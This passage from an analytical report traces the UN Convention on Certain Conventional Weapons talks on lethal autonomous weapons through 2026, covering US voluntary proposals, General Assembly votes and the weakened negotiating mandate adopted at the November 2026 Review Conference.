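Critics say that delay will make a ban impossible. At the 2017 meeting, Panama argued that developing the weapons would create powerful interests, which could then prevent governments from controlling the weapons. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, told Reuters, "If we wait then it almost gets to a stage where you're too late." He added that technological developments would overtake the talks.

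Armies have used much more of this technology since Wood left Geneva. Le Poidevin reported mounting concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Edwards pointed out that such weapons are not necessarily fully autonomous. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch cited growing reports that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons. There is much stronger evidence that AI now assists attacks than there is of how often weapons choose their own targets, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

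Battlefield use weakens the argument that the technology is too new. In November 2026 the United States itself cited "State practice in using autonomy" as evidence that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. If that experience is enough to support the conclusion, it is probably enough to start writing rules. But battlefield use also makes a treaty harder to obtain, because governments would have to give up weapons that they or their enemies already use.

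Calling a later ban "impossible" is still too strong, since the landmine and cluster-munition treaties banned weapons that armies had stockpiled for years. But the weapons would do harm in the meantime. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident in 2017 that a ban would come, according to Common Dreams' *'These Will Be Weapons of Mass Destruction'*. He was unsure only whether governments would act then or "wait for people to die first".

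### What the United States offered instead

The United States proposed voluntary measures. In November 2014 Meier suggested best practices for weapons reviews, which the parties could adopt by consensus in time for the 2016 Review Conference. In April 2016 he asked that conference to begin work on a nonbinding document describing a full review process. He called this an interim step and said it would not endorse developing the weapons. By 2020 the delegation wanted to add to the GGE's 11 guiding principles practices such as realistic testing and a new legal review when an army modifies a weapon.

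Dorosin proposed a nonbinding code of conduct in December 2021, two months after Wood left his post (The Daily Star, *US proposes ‘code of conduct’ at UN for killer robots*). Four years earlier he had told the GGE that negotiating such a code was premature. The United States had evidently decided that states now understood the subject well enough for voluntary rules, but it still rejected binding ones.

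On February 16, 2023, the United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The declaration lists practices for all military AI, including senior-level review, testing and the ability to shut a system down. Its breadth is an advantage because software that mistakes a hospital for a military base can cause deaths even if a person fires the weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover such software. More than 50 countries had endorsed a revised version by late 2024. The declaration remains voluntary, and it is unclear how actively the Trump administration promotes it.

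Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that any state could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity". In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration*, Stop Killer Robots ranked the commitments among the weakest any state had proposed in the UN talks. Wareham told delegates in March 2023, in *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*, that voluntary measures suit countries that oppose new law but want to appear to be "doing something". She feared the declaration could even encourage investment in the weapons, because it accepts their development as long as armies follow existing law and procedures.

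The State Department replied that states could apply its 2022 proposal immediately. Some supporters of a ban had been open to a similar compromise. In November 2017, Acheson reported, Argentina, Brazil and Chile were willing to consider a political declaration as an interim step toward a treaty. The United States opposed a declaration as premature too.

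## The dispute over starting treaty negotiations

From 2016 to 2026 the CCW parties argued over whether to stop discussing autonomous weapons and start negotiating an agreement on them. They rewrote the mandate for the talks several times. The later versions came closer to describing a treaty, but none used the word "negotiate".

### From the first mandate to the guiding principles

The first informal meeting of experts had a mandate only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the Review Conference asked the new Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to agree on possible recommendations. The United States accepted this mandate, which went further than discussion but was still well short of drafting a treaty.

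Brazil called for a ban at the group's first meeting, in November 2017, and Austria did so at the second, in April 2018. Both have helped lead the push for a treaty ever since.

China also announced its support in April 2018, but only for a ban on *using* fully autonomous weapons, which would have let armies develop, build and stockpile them. China also defined the weapons so narrowly that such a ban would have restricted its own forces little.

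In May 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 26 states in favor of a ban, 32 in favor of new law, and about a dozen opposed. It criticized the United States as one of five countries that had rejected negotiations outright the month before. The American delegation does not seem to have answered the Campaign directly. The nearest thing to a reply is a briefing paper from November 2017, "Why the U.S. Delegation Does Not Support a Ban on LAWS", which the United States still listed among its resources in September 2020.

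In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed that the GGE recommend negotiating a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of these weapons, meaning the selection and attack of targets. This was less than a total ban, because governments could have kept any autonomous weapon that people adequately controlled. The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed the proposal. Any one of them could have blocked it alone, and the group recommended only more discussion.

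That November the CCW's parties decided at their annual meeting how long the GGE would meet in 2019. The group had met for ten days in 2018, and Russia alone objected to ten more, so the parties settled for seven. The United States had helped to block treaty negotiations in August, but it did not try to shorten the discussions, because it wanted the GGE to work on weapons reviews and on how existing law applies.

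In August 2019 the GGE agreed on 11 guiding principles, and the annual meeting endorsed them in November. Under the principles, IHL applies to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should review new weapons. The United States already held all of these views, and the principles are not legally binding. They were the main result of the formal talks during Wood's time in Geneva.

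### A text without a treaty, 2021 to 2025

At the Review Conference of December 2021, after Wood had left, the United States and Russia both opposed a negotiating mandate, and the United States offered its voluntary code of conduct instead. The conference gave the GGE ten days in 2022 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let the group adopt an agenda, so the delegates had to meet informally.

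In November 2023 the parties agreed on a longer mandate for the GGE, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and report to the Review Conference in 2026. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch diplomatic statement from Netherlands and You, called this "a carefully crafted formula". The wording let supporters of a treaty work on provisions that could go into one, while the United States could treat the same provisions as material for voluntary guidelines.

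Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" on the basis of this draft. The statement appears in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.

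Forty-four states had endorsed the statement when Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted it to that November's annual meeting. They included France, which the Campaign had listed in April 2018 among the countries rejecting any negotiation of new law, and Germany, which had joined France in proposing a political declaration in 2017. Both had changed their view about starting negotiations but not necessarily about the result, because the statement referred to "an instrument" without specifying that it must be binding. Brazil (2025) did specify this in a separate paper. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

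### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where states decide by vote and no state has a veto. Austria, Brazil and 19 other states sponsored the Assembly's 2025 draft resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The First Committee, where all the Assembly's member states consider disarmament texts before the final vote, has approved four resolutions on the subject.

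| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The full Assembly adopted the first resolution on December 22, 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and the second on December 2, 2024, by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both. Russia voted against the resolution every year. China abstained in 2023.

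The American vote changed after President Trump returned to office, but the resolutions had changed too. The 2023 resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 resolution arranged informal consultations in New York. The 2025 text looked ahead to negotiations. In 2026 the committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The Biden administration had said in March 2023 that it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument, so it might have opposed the later texts too.

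These resolutions could not oblige the CCW to act, but the votes showed that few governments were willing to oppose talks. In 2026, only Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting no.

### The proposals for 2026

In den Bosch opened the GGE's last session in September 2026 by reminding delegates that their task was to agree on a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). On the final day, September 4, three diplomats said American and Russian opposition had put the text in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group still adopted its report by consensus that day.

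American and Russian representatives had first weakened the report by deleting or diluting provisions that had wide support, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group for international law, and clearly favors a treaty. But Human Rights Watch reported the same pressure to weaken the text, and a person familiar with the talks described it to the *Washington Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

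Governments then put forward three different plans for the Review Conference.

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, in three sessions. The group would submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Their proposal did not specify any prohibitions but would have built on the elements from September.
- Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower version on October 23. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.
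- The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a nonbinding instrument, in an official working paper of November 4. Edwards quoted from the paper directly, so the proposal does not rest on diplomats' rumors.

The American paper gave two practical reasons for preferring nonbinding rules to a treaty. Governments could adopt and update them faster as technology changed, and they would avoid creating separate legal regimes for countries that had ratified a treaty and those that had not. The second reason applies to almost any treaty, including the five CCW protocols that the United States has joined. The first is harder to dismiss, but spending five years on nonbinding rules weakens the argument that they are faster.

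The State Department would not discuss Schialer's plan. "We do not comment on ongoing negotiations," a spokesman told Løvold.

### The Review Conference of November 16 to 21, 2026

Russia began blocking CCW business before the conference opened. On November 12 and 13 it refused to approve the agendas of two annual meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, unless the parties restricted when observer organizations could speak. Russia's main target was the European Union, which had used its time as an observer to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda. The United States, Panama and Britain objected to the Russian conditions, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*.

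Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the same dispute disrupted the first day of the Review Conference. Once the delegates reached autonomous weapons, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish in one year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count of supporters midway through the week and put the worldwide total at 130.

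Nicole van Rooijen, the Campaign's director, told Edwards that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The Campaign had given roughly the same number in May 2018. Since then, the number of states it listed as favoring new law had risen from a few dozen to 130, but under the consensus rule they could not outvote a single opponent.

Løvold (2026) described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the mandate then shrank. By Thursday evening the main parts of the text were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law, though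 few delegates seemed to know what the term meant.

The supporters of a treaty made further concessions overnight. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and nonbinding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which would no longer have committed anyone to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

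The conference adopted the weaker version. The parties will work on an instrument for two more years, until 2028, and have not decided whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years." Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

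The mandate does go further than the previous one, which allowed the GGE to work only on elements of an instrument from 2024 to 2026. The GGE can now work on the instrument itself. The reported wording does not prevent Austria or Brazil from bringing a complete draft protocol to the first session. But any government that dislikes the draft can reply that it never agreed to negotiate a treaty, and it can refuse to adopt the result in 2028.

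### American and Russian obstruction

Løvold concluded that the United States and Russia both got what they wanted, but this is more accurate for Russia. The United States had asked for a five-year process with an explicitly nonbinding result. It got two years, and whether the result would be binding was left open. The process did not include a commitment to a treaty, however, and avoiding one was probably the main US aim.

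The two governments also obstructed in different ways. Russia used the consensus rule to shorten meetings in 2018 and block agendas in 2022 and 2026. The United States generally let the talks go ahead, and even proposed work for them, but opposed any step toward binding rules. Russia's tactics inconvenienced governments that wanted the CCW to clarify existing law, but the American position was as much of an obstacle to a treaty as the Russian one.

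It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 text. The reported objections to it came from Russia, and because Russia refused, the United States did not have to reveal whether it would have blocked the mandate alone. Its October vote and its working paper suggest it would at least have resisted a mandate for a binding protocol.

Supporters of a treaty also had a veto. Stop Killer Robots had urged them to reject any mandate without a specified outcome, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". They accepted one anyway, presumably because the GGE's old mandate was ending and a refusal could have left them with no talks. A government that is content without a treaty loses much less if talks lapse, so it can hold out longer. This helps explain why the majority made nearly all the concessions that night.

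Løvold quoted Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who wrote that the practice of consensus had shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

### Negotiating without a veto

One way around the problem is Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can require a conference on a new protocol. That majority is 65 parties, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

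States that are ready to negotiate may still be unwilling to force a conference on Washington and Moscow, and the loss of two supporters would end the majority. The conference would also have to decide how to adopt a protocol. If it followed the CCW's usual practice of consensus, any participating state could block the final text.

The General Assembly could instead start negotiations by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. But the text of that treaty was already finished, and the United States voted for it.

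A group of like-minded countries could also negotiate on their own, as supporters of the landmine and cluster-munition treaties did. In November, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare such a "parallel process". The group could set a deadline and write strict rules without Russian or American consent. It could also move quickly, since governments completed the landmine treaty about a year after Canada proposed the talks.

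The obvious drawback is that the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out of the treaty, at least at first, so it would mostly bind countries that are less advanced in these weapons. States that feel threatened by Russia might also hesitate to give up a weapon that Russia keeps, and some European governments have already left the landmine treaty for that reason. The states in Brazil's 2025 statement had offered to negotiate "within the CCW", and some of them may have meant this as a condition. It is therefore uncertain how many of the 130 supporters would join.

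A treaty can still influence countries that do not join it, as the landmine convention influenced US policy in 2014. That influence was limited, and in 2024 the Biden administration supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty but joined it in 2020.

A process outside the CCW is probably the quickest way to get binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the CCW is the better place to get rules that the main military powers accept, if they accept any. Governments could pursue both at once, but the new CCW mandate gives the more hesitant ones a reason to wait until 2028 before starting a process elsewhere.
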